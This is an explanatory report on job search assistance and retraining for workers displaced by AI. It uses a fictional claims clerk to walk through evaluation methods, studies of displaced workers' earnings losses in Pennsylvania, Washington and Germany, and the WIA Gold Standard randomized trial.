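# Job search assistance and retraining for workers displaced by AI

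## Losing a job, and the two ways of helping

Job search assistance and retraining are the two main services that governments offer to displaced workers, people who lose a steady job because the work has gone and not because of their conduct. Job search assistance helps them find a job that uses the skills they already have, through meetings with an adviser, job leads, help with applications and checks on how hard they are looking. Retraining prepares them for a different occupation through teaching in a classroom or on the job. Economists call both active labor market programs, which are public programs that try to move unemployed people into work rather than only pay them benefits.

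Governments built these services for earlier shocks such as the Depression, factory automation and imports. AI displaces a different group of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that American office and administrative occupations will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, the most of any major group, partly because employers are adopting AI and other automation for office work.

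### The American system since 1962

The United States has had a national network of public employment offices since the Wagner-Peyser Act of 1933, but Heinrich (2016), in *Workforce Development in the United States*, dates the official federal training system to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, when automation was already the worry. The act's programs enrolled 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972, according to Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*. Men typically learned machine work, car repair or welding, and women learned clerical work, which is now among the jobs software is taking over. Jacobs describes the later laws in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 moved decisions toward cities and states and put people into subsidized public jobs. The Job Training Partnership Act of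 1982 concentrated on people with low incomes. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 opened job search help to everyone and gave trainees vouchers for courses they chose. Its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014, let people start training without first going through more general services. WIOA now funds about 2,500 American Job Centers, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes its two main activities as career services and training.

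### A claims clerk in week two

Carol is a fictional insurance claims clerk. She checks forms, calculates what the insurer owes and phones policyholders when something is missing. These tasks are all listed under *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks* in O*NET OnLine, a federally backed database of occupations. The United States had 256,700 such clerks in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Financial Clerks*, projects 9,500 fewer by 2034, a fall of 4%, because technology lets each clerk do more work. Carol's employer lays her off after buying software that settles simple claims by itself.

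She applies for unemployment benefits. Her state has to screen all new claimants for those most likely to use up their benefits before finding work, and a clerk from a shrinking occupation could easily be one of them. She gets a notice to attend a meeting under a program called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments (RESEA). The Department of Labor tracked how states run the program and found that the first meeting usually happens within two weeks of the notice.

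The Department of Labor's *Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Allotments and Operating Guidance* (2026) sets out five tasks for the adviser in that meeting. She goes through Carol's log of job applications and the supporting papers with her, one to one. She gives Carol job and career information that fits her case, enrolls her with the public employment service, helps her draw up a reemployment plan if she needs the help, and refers her to other services, which can include training. Some states add to this. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Reemployment Service & Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program*, claimants there also fill in an inventory of their search methods, their confidence and anything that might hurt their chances of being hired, and staff then agree on a job goal with them and discuss openings.

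A good adviser might tell Carol to try hospital billing offices. The work resembles hers, and median pay is only slightly lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of billing clerks to stay almost level through 2034, because growth in health care will roughly offset the jobs lost to better invoicing software.

Attendance is compulsory, and if Carol does not turn up, the state may stop her benefits until she does. The help is cheap. WIOA's adult program spent an average of $1,745 per person on career services in the year to June 2025, according to the Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report*. That figure covers every career service a person used, not just one meeting. Attending takes Carol a morning, and she keeps looking for work in the meantime.

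### Six months in a classroom

Suppose Carol and her adviser decide instead that claims work has no future. RESEA money cannot pay for training, so she needs a WIOA voucher, which she can spend only with an approved provider. Vouchers average about $2,500, according to *Workforce Development in the US* (Holzer, 2025), a review of the American evidence. If tuition costs more, she may have to borrow, as over two-thirds of students in certificate programs do.

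She picks a six-month certificate course for medical records specialists, who compile and maintain patient files. Employers in that field typically want a credential beyond high school but short of a degree, and she doesn't have one. The course, which is invented, as she is, covers medical vocabulary, coding systems and records software, and ends with an exam. She may not reach the exam, since Holzer puts the average completion rate in certificate programs at about 60%. Even if she finishes, she may not get the job. The Labor Department recorded training-related employment for only 37.4% of trainees in WIOA's adult program.

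The larger cost of the course is the pay Carol loses while she takes it. Suppose she would have found work after ten weeks with search help alone. The course keeps her out of work for 26 weeks, so she loses 16 weeks' pay, or about $14,900 at the 2024 median for claims clerks ($48,450 a year). That is six times the value of the voucher. Unemployment benefits may cover part of her loss, but the public then bears that part.

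Whether the course pays off depends on the job Carol would have found without it. Medical records specialists earned a median of $50,250 in 2024, just $1,800 more than claims clerks. If she would otherwise have worked as a claims clerk, the raise would take nearly ten years to cover the lost pay and the voucher, which together come to about $17,400. If the best job she could have found was as an information clerk, at a median of $43,730, it would take about two and a half years.

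Search help makes sense when suitable jobs exist but are hard to find. This can be true even in a shrinking occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 102,200 openings a year for financial clerks of all kinds, all to replace workers who leave. Retraining is useful when the available jobs need skills the worker doesn't have. Neither creates jobs directly. If no office within driving distance is hiring, the adviser has nowhere to send Carol, and if hospitals already have plenty of certified applicants, she will be at a disadvantage against them even with her new certificate.

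### Why placement rates prove little

Agencies often report how many of their clients found work. The Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs* gives an employment rate of 69.0% for people in the second quarter after they left WIOA's program for displaced workers, which offers both training and career services. The rate was 66.8% for people who left the public employment service, which mainly offers search help. The gap could just as well come from differences between the people who used each program as from training.

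People choose whether to train, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Someone who signs up for six months of classes may have savings, a working spouse and a lot of drive, and might have done better than average without the course. Or she may have already sent out eighty applications and heard nothing. The placement rate can therefore make the training look more or less effective than it is, and doesn't show which.

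Comparing the same person before and after the course does not solve the problem either, because earnings often dip just before people enroll, and the dip is frequently why they enroll. Say Carol earned $48,000 in her last full year at the insurer, $22,000 in the year she lost the job and started the course, and $41,000 in the year after it. Her earnings rose by $19,000. A colleague who lost her job the same day and took no course went from $48,000 to $22,000 to $42,000. The colleague's earnings rose by $20,000, so by that comparison the course cost Carol $1,000. Economists call the drop before enrollment Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, and an evaluation that ignores it will attribute to the program a recovery that would have happened without it.

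### Finding the colleague

The hard part of evaluating a program is finding similar workers who didn't get its help. The most trusted method is random assignment, which uses a lottery to decide which eligible applicants get an offer. With enough applicants, the two groups will have about the same drive, savings and earlier drop in earnings, so any later difference in earnings comes from the offer. Holzer calls this the strongest method, but notes that if people who lose the lottery find a similar course elsewhere, the trial will understate how useful training is.

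When no lottery decided who got training, researchers can match each trainee with an untrained person of the same age, schooling and work history. Matching on one quarter of earnings is not enough, because of two people who earned $5,000, one may be a steady worker having a bad quarter and the other someone who never earns more. Holzer reads the research as showing that matching on at least eight quarters of work history before enrollment, within the same local labor market, can come close to the results of some randomized trials. Jacobs is more doubtful, because no dataset records traits like willingness to take initiative.

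A third design compares applicants whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. If applicants are assigned to officials more or less by chance, the assignment works like a lottery. Suppose a strict official approves 50 of every 100 applicants for training and a lenient one approves 70, and the lenient official's 100 applicants later earn $400 a year more on average. The 20 extra approvals must account for the whole difference, so each was worth an average of $400 divided by 0.20, or $2,000 a year. That figure applies only to borderline applicants, whom one official would approve and another would refuse, and it is wrong if lenient officials also help their applicants in other ways.

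Any of these designs can give an effect per person offered training or an effect per person trained, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a lottery offers training to 1,000 people, 400 enroll, and the 1,000 go on to earn an average of $600 a year more than those who lost the lottery. The effect per person offered training is $600. If the offer did nothing for the 600 who didn't enroll, the effect per person trained is $600 divided by 0.4, or $1,500. If 15% of the lottery's losers found an equivalent course, the offer raised the share trained by only 25 percentage points, and the effect per person trained becomes $2,400. A legislature deciding whether to fund the program needs the effect per person offered training, because it cannot make people enroll, while Carol, who is deciding whether to enroll, cares about the effect per person trained.

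### Lock-in, threat and crowding out

The measured effect of training depends heavily on when researchers measure it. Four months after the start of Carol's course, perhaps 10 of the 100 people in it have jobs, compared with 45 of 100 similar people who never enrolled. This shortfall of 35 is the lock-in effect, the fall in employment while people are in a program and searching less. Two years later, the trainees may be ahead, 78 to 72. A study that stopped at four months would make the course look harmful, and one that began counting on graduation day would leave out the employment lost during the course.

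Compulsory programs can have an effect before they begin. Suppose 100 people on benefits receive a notice like Carol's and 100 similar people do not. By the day of the meeting, 12 people in the first group and 7 in the second have left benefits. The extra 5 left to avoid the program, before any adviser had helped them. This is called the threat effect. Some may have taken a job they were hesitating over, and others may simply have given up their claim.

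The research firm Abt Global evaluated the predecessor of RESEA and found that it shortened time on benefits by an average of 1.3 weeks and raised first-year earnings by $465, or 2%. Only about half of the fall in the number of claimants came from people working more, and the rest came from people who were off benefits but not working. How states responded to missed meetings appeared to matter, so part of the saving may have come from people who avoided the meetings or lost their benefits for missing one.

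Crowding out, in which a job seeker who received help gets a job that another would have had, is harder to see because it affects people outside the program. Suppose 20 former clerks in one town are competing for ten billing jobs. Without a program, each half of the group would get five jobs on average. If an adviser coaches ten of the clerks and they get seven of the jobs, only three are left for the others. Even a randomized comparison would make the program look successful, with 70% of the coached clerks employed against 30% of the others, although the total number employed is still ten. Crowding out is a greater risk when there are few vacancies per job seeker. A French experiment was designed to measure the size of the effect.

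### Faster, and in more occupations

Results from past programs may not apply to AI if it displaces workers faster or in more occupations, and the early studies that Brookings compares disagree about its effect on jobs so far. If displacement is faster, more people will lose their jobs in a given month than advisers, classrooms and vacancies can absorb, and the occupation a course prepares people for may shrink before they graduate. The official projection for Carol's occupation is a loss of about 950 jobs a year, slow enough that employers could manage it by not replacing people who retire. Losing the same 9,500 jobs in one year would be much harder to manage, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it is generally conservative in adjusting its projections for emerging technologies. If AI affects more occupations, the neighboring jobs that an adviser would suggest first will shrink too.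 Some of Carol's neighboring jobs are already shrinking. The Bureau projects 17% fewer payroll clerks by 2034, and in *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* it projects a 6% decline by 2035 for that group, the natural step up from her old job. If billing and medical records jobs also declined, search help would steer her toward jobs with the same future as the one she lost, and retraining would have to prepare her for work less like her old job than six months in a classroom can.

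## What displaced workers lose: mass layoffs in Pennsylvania and Washington State

Carol's choice between search help and a course depended on what her next job would pay. When people lose a job after many years with one employer, their next job usually pays much less, and the gap is still there years later. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured this gap in Pennsylvania, where steel and other manufacturers were cutting jobs in the early 1980s.

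### Thirteen years of pay records

Employers in Pennsylvania report every employee's pay to the state each quarter so the state can set unemployment insurance taxes and benefits. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) links these reports for 5% of the state's wage and salary workers from 1974 to 1986 to records of each employer's size, industry and location. The sample was limited to people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firms between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 stayed. Those who left were 37 on average, and three years before leaving they had earned about $23,000 a year in 1987 dollars.

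The records do not give the reason for leaving, so they don't distinguish people who quit for a better job from people who lost theirs. The economists therefore focused on workers whose firms, by the year after the worker left, employed over 30% fewer people than at their late-1970s peak. Few people leave such a firm by choice, and a firm that cuts that many jobs is laying off good workers as well as poor performers.

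The Pennsylvania sample also excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in the state. About a fifth of the long-tenured workers who left their jobs never earned wages in Pennsylvania again, and the records don't show whether they stayed unemployed, retired, moved away or became self-employed. The results therefore describe people who got back to work and leave out some of the worst cases.

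### How the loss is calculated

The earnings loss is what a displaced worker earns minus what she would have earned if the firm had kept her on for the rest of the period. Nobody can observe the second figure, so the economists estimated it from the workers who stayed in their jobs. For worker *i* in quarter *t*, their basic equation amounts to this:

earnings(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + *b*·*x*(*i*, *t*) + *d*(*k*) + *e*(*i*, *t*)

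Here *a* is the worker's own permanent level of pay, *g* is the change in pay shared by everyone that quarter, *x* covers age and sex, and *e* is chance. The term *d*(*k*) is the effect of displacement *k* quarters after the worker left, with *k* negative in the quarters before, and is zero for people who kept their jobs. The economists began measuring this effect five years before the layoff, because trouble at a firm can cut people's pay long before they lose their jobs.

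Ray, an invented machinist, is laid off from his plant in early 1980. In 1974 he averaged $6,000 a quarter in constant dollars, while similar workers who would keep their jobs averaged $6,300. By early 1986 Ray works in a warehouse and earns $4,900 a quarter, $1,100 less than in 1974. The other workers now earn $6,700, which is $400 more than in 1974. Ray would presumably have had the same raise if he had kept his job, which would have brought his pay to $6,400. His loss is therefore $1,500 a quarter, or 25% of his 1974 pay. Subtracting his 1986 pay from theirs would give $1,800, which overstates the loss because it includes the $300 gap that already existed in 1974.

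Ray's loss matches the average that Jacobson and colleagues found. Six years after a mass layoff, workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their earlier pay. Their pay had begun to slip three years before they left, and by their last quarter in the job it was about $1,000 less than expected. Temporary layoffs had also become more common for them in those years. A later comparison in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) puts their earnings at the time of the job loss about 40% below what was expected. They recovered some of this over the next three years and then almost nothing more. Over six years, the losses came to about two years' pay.

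Because earnings start falling before the layoff, it is easy to underestimate the loss. If the economists had used only the last year before the layoff as a baseline, their estimate would have been nearly 50% smaller. Suppose Ray was already earning $700 a quarter less than expected in that year. Measured from that lower pay, his loss would look like $800 a quarter instead of $1,500.

The estimated loss was larger when the economists allowed each worker's pay to grow at its own rate, to account for the possibility that firms lay off people whose pay was already growing slowly. The loss fell to about $1,200 a quarter when they compared displaced workers with colleagues who had survived the same layoffs. The survivors' pay had also fallen behind that of other workers, so people who keep their jobs in a mass layoff lose earnings too.

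Workers who left firms that were shrinking less recovered their earnings within three to five years. Many of them had probably quit, so this is weak evidence that losing a job outside a mass layoff does little harm. Losses also rose with tenure. *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2011) uses Washington State records to show that, four years after losing their jobs, workers with one and a half to three years of tenure had earnings losses of 10%, against more than 30% for those with over six years. Minimum-wage workers lose little in the long run because their next job pays about the same.

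### Where the job was, and where the next one is

Jacobson and colleagues (1993), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, report that the loss varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local labor market and the worker's old industry. After five years, workers from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year, while those from finance and services, which would include an insurer like Carol's, were losing $2,530.

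In 1982 and 1983, unemployment averaged 13.5% in Pittsburgh and 8.5% in Philadelphia, and workers who lost jobs around Pittsburgh ended up about $700 a quarter worse off than those around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average long-term loss would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state's economy had been as strong as Philadelphia's, so a shortage of nearby jobs did not explain most of the loss.

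The type of new job mattered more. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing were earning 38% less than expected six years later, while those who stayed lost about half that. Workers who returned to the same narrow industry lost about as much (20%) as those who moved to a different branch of manufacturing (18%). Those who returned, such as a steelworker who found another steel job, could still use their industry-specific skills, so losing those skills can't explain most of their loss. Part of the old pay must have depended on the particular employer.

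### Fewer hours, or less pay for each hour

Most states record workers' earnings but not their hours. Washington State also records paid hours, because it uses them to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. Lachowska and colleagues could therefore work out how much of the lost earnings came from working fewer hours and how much from lower hourly pay.

The study compared 2,690 workers who lost their jobs around mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with the same employer, with 13,290 workers who kept their jobs through 2014. Everyone in both groups had claimed unemployment benefits at some point. Workers in the comparison group had usually done so during a short temporary layoff, so their jobs were somewhat insecure too.

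In the quarter after the job loss, displaced workers earned 49% less than expected, mostly because they were working less. Five years later they were working only about an hour a week less than expected, but their earnings were still about 16% lower than expected. Around 70% of the remaining loss came from lower hourly pay, which had dropped by about 12% when they lost their jobs and had barely recovered. When the economists dropped the condition about benefit claims, the five-year loss was 23%, close to the Pennsylvania figure. Only 28% of the displaced workers in Washington came from manufacturing, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania.

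### The employer, the match and the rest

A displaced worker might earn less per hour at a new employer for several reasons. Some firms pay everyone more than other firms would. Economists call this an employer premium and estimate it from people who change jobs. If workers' pay generally rises when they join a firm and falls when they leave, the firm pays a premium. The worker may also have been an unusually good match for her old employer, and earned more there than her general level of pay and the firm's premium would predict.

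Suppose Carol would make $21 an hour at an average employer, and the insurer she worked for paid all its staff 5% extra. That would bring her wage to $22.05, but she was making $23.30. The other $1.25 is the value of the match between her and the insurer. If she moves to a hospital that also pays 5% extra, she will lose that $1.25 and make $22.05, 5% less than before. At a hospital that pays no premium, she will make $21, a loss of 10%.

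Lachowska and colleagues did this for the whole state, using 22.9 million yearly records. They found that lost premiums explained 17% of the fall in hourly pay after five years and lost matches explained 57%. The remaining 26% came from other effects of losing a job, such as lost seniority or suspicion from other employers. When reduced hours are included, about $30 of every $100 in lost earnings came from fewer hours, $12 from worse-paying employers, $40 from lost matches and $18 from these other effects.

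Seventy percent of the workers found jobs with employers in the same or a higher fifth of the pay-premium ranking, but were paid less than before. For the 30% who moved to a lower fifth, the change of employer accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop in hourly pay.

The match is the least satisfying part of the breakdown, because the economists calculate it as what is left after allowing for the worker and the firm. A match can be valuable because a worker's skills suit the job or because the firm's pay rules favor her. Searching longer might turn up another employer who needs the same skills, but other employers won't follow the old firm's pay rules. The share of the loss due to lost matches grew over the five years, which suggests that people were not finding better matches. That makes sense if they had stayed in the old job for years because it suited them unusually well.

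### Why the answer differs in Germany

The results in Germany were almost the opposite. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) studied men who had lost full-time jobs in mass layoffs or closures at West German workplaces with at least 50 employees. It matched each man with a similar one who had not lost his job at that point. Ten years later, the displaced men were earning about 15% less than their matches. Lost employer premiums explained roughly three-quarters of the fall in their daily wages over the first few years.

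Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups started and ended at different kinds of employers. More of the German men had worked for high-paying employers, so they had more to lose by moving. Schmieder and colleagues recalculated their result as if the German men had moved between high-paying and low-paying employers in the same proportions as the Washington workers. The employers' share of the wage loss fell from about 75% to about 50%. When they applied the German pattern of moves to the Washington workers, the employers' share rose from about 15% to a little over 30%.

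This still leaves a large gap. In Germany, people who moved to a better-paying employer generally got a raise, as the premiums would predict, but in Washington people who made the same kind of move often took a pay cut or gained very little. Schmieder and colleagues suggest that the unusually deep 2008 recession could be the cause. Lachowska and colleagues point instead to formal occupational training, which is more important in Germany and could make a worker's value depend less on one particular job. They call this speculation, but if it is true, it matters a great deal for retraining, because widely recognized qualifications would protect people before they lose their jobs.

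The disagreement also affects how much of the workers' loss is a loss to society. The economist Robert Hall pointed out that if a firm was paying someone more than her work was worth, and she quickly finds an equally productive job at normal pay, she is poorer but the economy produces as much as before. The economy produces less when a worker loses a job that suited her well. By the German figures, much of the loss could be a transfer away from workers, but the Washington figures imply that more of it is lost output.

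### Time without work, and recessions

People who are out of work for longer also come back to lower pay. In Germany, workers who went straight into a new job lost about 5% of their daily wage in the short run and later made up most of it. Those who were out of work for one to three months lost about 10%, and were still about 6% down five years later. Workers with longer gaps had larger and more lasting losses. About half of this pattern disappears once Schmieder and colleagues account for which employers people joined, so long searches lower pay partly because they end at firms that pay everyone less.

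Some of these people may have searched for longer because employers could see that they had weaker prospects. If so, getting them into work sooner would not make up the whole difference. But Schmieder and co-authors found in earlier research that time out of work itself lowers the next wage.

Recessions make these losses worse. In Germany, the initial loss of annual earnings rises from 13% at the top of the business cycle to 25% at the bottom. Schmieder and colleagues report that Davis and von Wachter (2011) found a rise from 18% to 25% in the United States. Davis and von Wachter also followed displaced Americans for twenty years. For workers displaced in a typical recession, losses over that period, discounted to the date of the job loss, averaged about 2.5 years of earlier pay. For someone on Carol's salary, that would be about $121,000.

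In the German study, differences in who lost their jobs explained almost none of the extra losses in recessions. The average time out of work roughly doubled in recessions, from a little over two months, and the firms that were hiring paid less. Lower wage premiums at these new employers accounted for about half of the extra wage loss.

### Skills that the old occupation no longer wants

The evidence above doesn't show how much of the loss comes from changes in the work itself, which matters most for people who lose their jobs to software. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured these changes using online job advertisements. For each occupation, they calculated how much the share of advertisements asking for computer or software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with the earnings of people who had lost jobs in that occupation.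 If that share rose from 20% to 50%, the occupation's score would be 0.30.

Braxton and Taska concluded that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. People who keep their jobs can often go on working in the old way. If they lose those jobs, they find that new ones in the same occupation require software they have never used, so they move to an occupation where their skills are still good enough but the pay is lower. In line with this, Braxton and Taska found that the larger losses in fast-changing occupations were concentrated among people who left the occupation.

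Requirements rose fastest in fields such as architecture, engineering, business and finance, and slowest in fields such as food service and transportation. The fast-changing occupations had more graduates, more older workers and more cognitive tasks. Their workers are more like the office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI than like the Pennsylvania steelworkers.

The 45% cannot be added to the Washington percentages, because the two studies divide up the same loss in different ways. If a worker had spent fifteen years mastering her employer's outdated claims system, the Washington study would attribute her loss to the end of her match with that employer, while Braxton and Taska would attribute it to technological change. The 45% also doesn't mean that a software course would recover that share of the loss, since an employer may still prefer a younger applicant who has used the program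 for five years.

Applying the result to AI raises a more serious difficulty. In an online appendix, Braxton and Taska show that the occupations with the fastest-rising software requirements kept, on average, the same share of employment, and their pay rose. The jobs were still there for anyone who learned the new tools. If AI instead reduces the number of claims clerks, teaching Carol the software that replaced her will not get her a claims clerk job.

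Workers in a shrinking occupation do not always lose a lot of income, though. Michaels and co-authors found that Swedish workers whose occupations declined unexpectedly earned about 2–5% less in total between 1986 and 2013 than similar workers. The figure covers everyone who started in those occupations, including people who never lost a job. The lowest-paid lost considerably more, but for most people a slow decline cost much less than a sudden layoff.

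### What two years of college can win back

Workers need substantial retraining to make up for earnings losses as large as those in Pennsylvania. Jacobson and colleagues calculated in 2011 that a displaced worker needs, on average, the equivalent of two academic years of study to recover from a 20% loss. They estimated that federal training vouchers covered about a tenth of what a long-tenured worker would need.

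Whether the gain covers the pay a student gives up depends mostly on her age and on whether she can work while she studies. Suppose a woman who used to earn $50,000 can now earn $40,000. If she studies full time for two years without working, she gives up $80,000 and afterwards earns $10,000 a year more. Before counting tuition or interest, she breaks even eight years after finishing, which is at age 50 if she starts at 40. If she starts at 57 and retires at 65, she never recovers the full amount. Evening classes alongside a full-time job would take longer but cost her almost no pay. Jacobson and colleagues argue that any serious program for these workers must let them keep working while they train.

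They were proposing such a program, and they thought well-chosen training could return at least as much as ordinary schooling does for young people. But they limited this claim to people with the preparation and interest to finish a demanding course, and accepted that many older and less-skilled workers would not benefit much. The subject matters too. Science, technology and engineering courses lead to well-paid work, but many who enroll did badly in high school math, which they need to finish. Building trades and some health care specialties also pay well and depend more on practical skill.

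### What search help could recover, and what retraining could

Job search assistance can most directly reduce time out of work, which accounts for the smaller part of long-tenured workers' losses. As a rule of thumb, Jacobson and colleagues attribute 15% of lost income to unemployment and 85% to lower pay afterwards. If an adviser got Carol back to work two weeks sooner, she would gain about $1,900, a good return on an inexpensive meeting. But if her new job paid 16% less than her old one, she would lose about $7,800 in the first year and most of that again every year after.

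An adviser could do more by steering her to a higher-paying employer. If that raised her new salary by 5%, she would earn about $2,000 more a year for as long as the increase lasted. The German results suggest that the gains could be large, while in Washington this would mainly help the 30% who moved to lower-paying employers. More job leads might also help her find a better match, but most of the Washington workers did not find one in five years of searching on their own.

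Braxton and Taska's 45% is a rough upper limit on the share of lost earnings that retraining could recover by updating old skills. A course that leads to a better-paid occupation could in principle recover more.

Neither job search assistance nor retraining can restore workers' seniority or the value of knowing their old employer's systems and customers. Jacobson and colleagues thought that wage insurance, which temporarily pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new wages, was more likely than retraining to reduce the losses but harder to get through Congress.

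## The American experiment that tested job search help against training

The WIA Gold Standard Evaluation was a randomized trial, paid for by the Labor Department, of the department's two main programs for adult job seekers. Help from advisers raised earnings, but training apparently did not. This is surprising because losses as large as those in Pennsylvania seem to call for retraining, since a few meetings with an adviser can't replace a quarter of someone's pay. The evaluation is the only randomized trial of these programs, and defenders of training doubt that it was a fair test.

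The Dislocated Worker program mainly serves people who have been laid off and are unlikely to return to their old occupation. The Adult program is open to anyone aged 18 or over and gives priority to people on low incomes when money is short.

### Three groups in 28 areas

The research firm Mathematica led the trial and published the 30-month results in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). According to the report, the firm chose 30 local workforce areas at random so that the findings would apply to the whole country. Twenty-six agreed to take part, and Mathematica replaced two of the other four. The resulting 28 areas had more than 200 job centers.

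From November 2011 to April 2013, staff randomly assigned 35,665 people to three groups, and 34,429 of them stayed in the study. The basic group could use the centers' computers, job listings and some workshops, with a little help from staff. The adviser group could also meet a counselor one-to-one, who went over their test results, helped with their job search and planned further services. The training-offer group could get all of this and, if they qualified, public money for a course, usually as a voucher.

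Job centers were reluctant to turn people away, so 88% of participants went into the training-offer group and about 6% into each of the others. The limits on services lasted 15 months, after which anyone could apply for any service. The trial left out veterans, people in the separate program for workers who lose jobs to trade, and people referred by employers. It also had no group that went without help, as Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More* points out, so it can't show whether the basic services help.

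To measure earnings, Mathematica surveyed a sample of participants about all their jobs, and 4,777 of them answered the 30-month survey. It also obtained 36 months of employers' wage reports for 33,773 people. These reports don't depend on memory, but they leave out the self-employed, most farm workers and people paid off the books.

Participants generally had weaker prospects than Carol, the claims clerk. About 77% had no more than a high school diploma, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. Unemployment was also high, averaging 8.1% in 2012, and funding for the two programs was at its lowest in over a decade.

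### What each service added

The table shows the average difference per person offered each service, in 2012 dollars.

| | Adviser, compared with basic services | Training offer, compared with adviser | Training offer and adviser, compared with basic services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings over 30 months (survey) | +$7,133 | −$3,684 | +$3,449 |
| Earnings over 36 months (employer records) | +$3,296 | −$1,451 | +$1,845 |
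| Share employed after 30 months (survey) | 79% against 75% | 79% against 79% | 79% against 75% |
| Cost of all services used | +$847 | +$133 | +$980 |
| Net benefit to participants | +$6,630 | −$3,274 | +$3,356 |
| Net benefit to taxpayers | +$1,943 | −$1,773 | +$170 |
| Net benefit to society | +$8,573 | −$5,046 | +$3,526 |
| Net benefit to society, using employer records | +$3,082 | −$2,426 | +$657 |

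Mathematica tested whether the differences could be due to chance, and those tests imply rough 95% margins of error. The margin for the advisers' effect on earnings is under $6,000 in the survey and about $3,000 in the employer records. The advisers therefore probably did raise earnings, but based on the employer records, the gain could be anywhere from a few hundred dollars to more than $6,000. The margin for the training offer is larger than the difference itself in both sources, so the offer could have raised or lowered earnings.

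The net benefits are just as uncertain, because they consist mostly of earnings. For each person in the adviser group, the government collected an extra $2,187 in taxes and saved $554 on public assistance, which more than covered the $799 it spent on additional services. Almost all of the $5,046 loss from the training offer is lost wages and fringe benefits.

In the first quarter, the training-offer group earned $683 less than the adviser group, according to employer records, as one would expect from lock-in while people are in class. The difference in earnings between the two groups was not statistically significant in any later quarter.

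The $3,296 gain from advisers looks implausibly large. The adviser group received an average of only 27 minutes more one-to-one help than the basic group, and 61% of the adviser group got some, compared with 47% of the basic group. If the whole gain went to the extra 14 people in every 100 who got help, each of them gained about $23,500 over three years, more than half of what the average person in the basic group earned in total.

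The gain may have come from several services, since the adviser group also went to more workshops and took more skills tests. Its members were also more likely to earn a credential from a course (24% against 15%), even though the program wasn't paying for it. Some of the benefit attributed to advisers may therefore have come from training they helped people choose. Because unemployment was so high, some may also have come from people in the adviser group taking jobs that others would otherwise have got.

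The survey and the employer records also differ on how long the gain lasted. In the survey, the adviser group was still earning $963 a quarter more after 30 months, while in the employer records the gain had gone by the third year. The employer records are probably more reliable, because they include the one in four people in each group who didn't answer the survey. The advisers were worth their cost even on the figures from the employer records.

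### Displaced workers and other adults

The survey suggests that displaced workers gained more from advisers than other adults did, and lost far more from the training offer.

| Net benefit per person offered (survey) | Participants | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Adult program | +$4,626 | +$1,514 | +$6,140 |
| Adviser, Dislocated Worker program | +$8,963 | +$2,405 | +$11,368 |
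| Training offer, Adult program | +$523 | −$855 | −$332 |
| Training offer, Dislocated Worker program | −$8,287 | −$2,989 | −$11,276 |

This fits the example of Carol's course, in which lost pay was the main cost. Displaced workers can usually earn more than other participants, so they give up more pay while they train. In the first quarter, the training offer reduced displaced workers' earnings by over $1,000 and other adults' by less than $100, though neither figure was statistically significant.

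The results differ in the employer records, where displaced workers in the training-offer group earned $5,900 in the last quarter covered, compared with $5,374 in the adviser group. Displaced workers with access to an adviser earned about $400 less than those with basic services only. These differences were also not statistically significant. Earlier non-random studies had also found training less useful for displaced workers than for other adults, but the trial's estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

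### Nine more trainees in every hundred

People in the adviser and basic groups couldn't get training paid for by the program, but they could still get it elsewhere. Within 30 months, 50% of the training-offer group had enrolled in a course, compared with 41% of the adviser group and 34% of the basic group. Those who enrolled from the adviser and basic groups mostly paid for it themselves or found other funding.

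Only 31% of the group offered training used the program's own money for it in the first 15 months. Some people didn't qualify, some needed a job right away, and many areas ran out of training funds.

The offer therefore added only nine trainees per hundred people. On average, the training-offer group spent 392 hours in training and the adviser group 302. Mathematica estimated that training cost almost the same in both groups, at $3,223 per person in the training-offer group and $3,259 in the adviser group. The offer mainly changed who paid, with taxpayers paying $299 more per person and participants $335 less.

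Dividing the effect per person offered training by 0.09 gives the effect per extra person trained, provided the offer made no difference to anyone else. In the employer records, the training-offer group was ahead by an average of $149 a quarter in the third year. That is about $1,660 a quarter, or $6,600 a year, for each extra trainee, which would make the training an excellent investment. In the last quarter of the survey, the same group was behind by $191, a loss of about $2,100 a quarter for each extra trainee. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

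If the survey's 30-month figure of −$3,684 came entirely from the extra trainees, each of them would have lost about $41,000, nearly as much as the $43,211 that the average person in the adviser group earned in that time. This is not believable, because 80% of trainees in the training-offer group had jobs by the end. Much of the measured loss must be chance or an effect on other people.

For the same reason, the trial could easily have missed a real gain. In the fifth quarter of the survey, the two groups' earnings differed by $541, which was not statistically significant. If a difference of that size came from the extra trainees alone, training would have to change each one's earnings by about $6,000 a quarter, more than the average participant earned.

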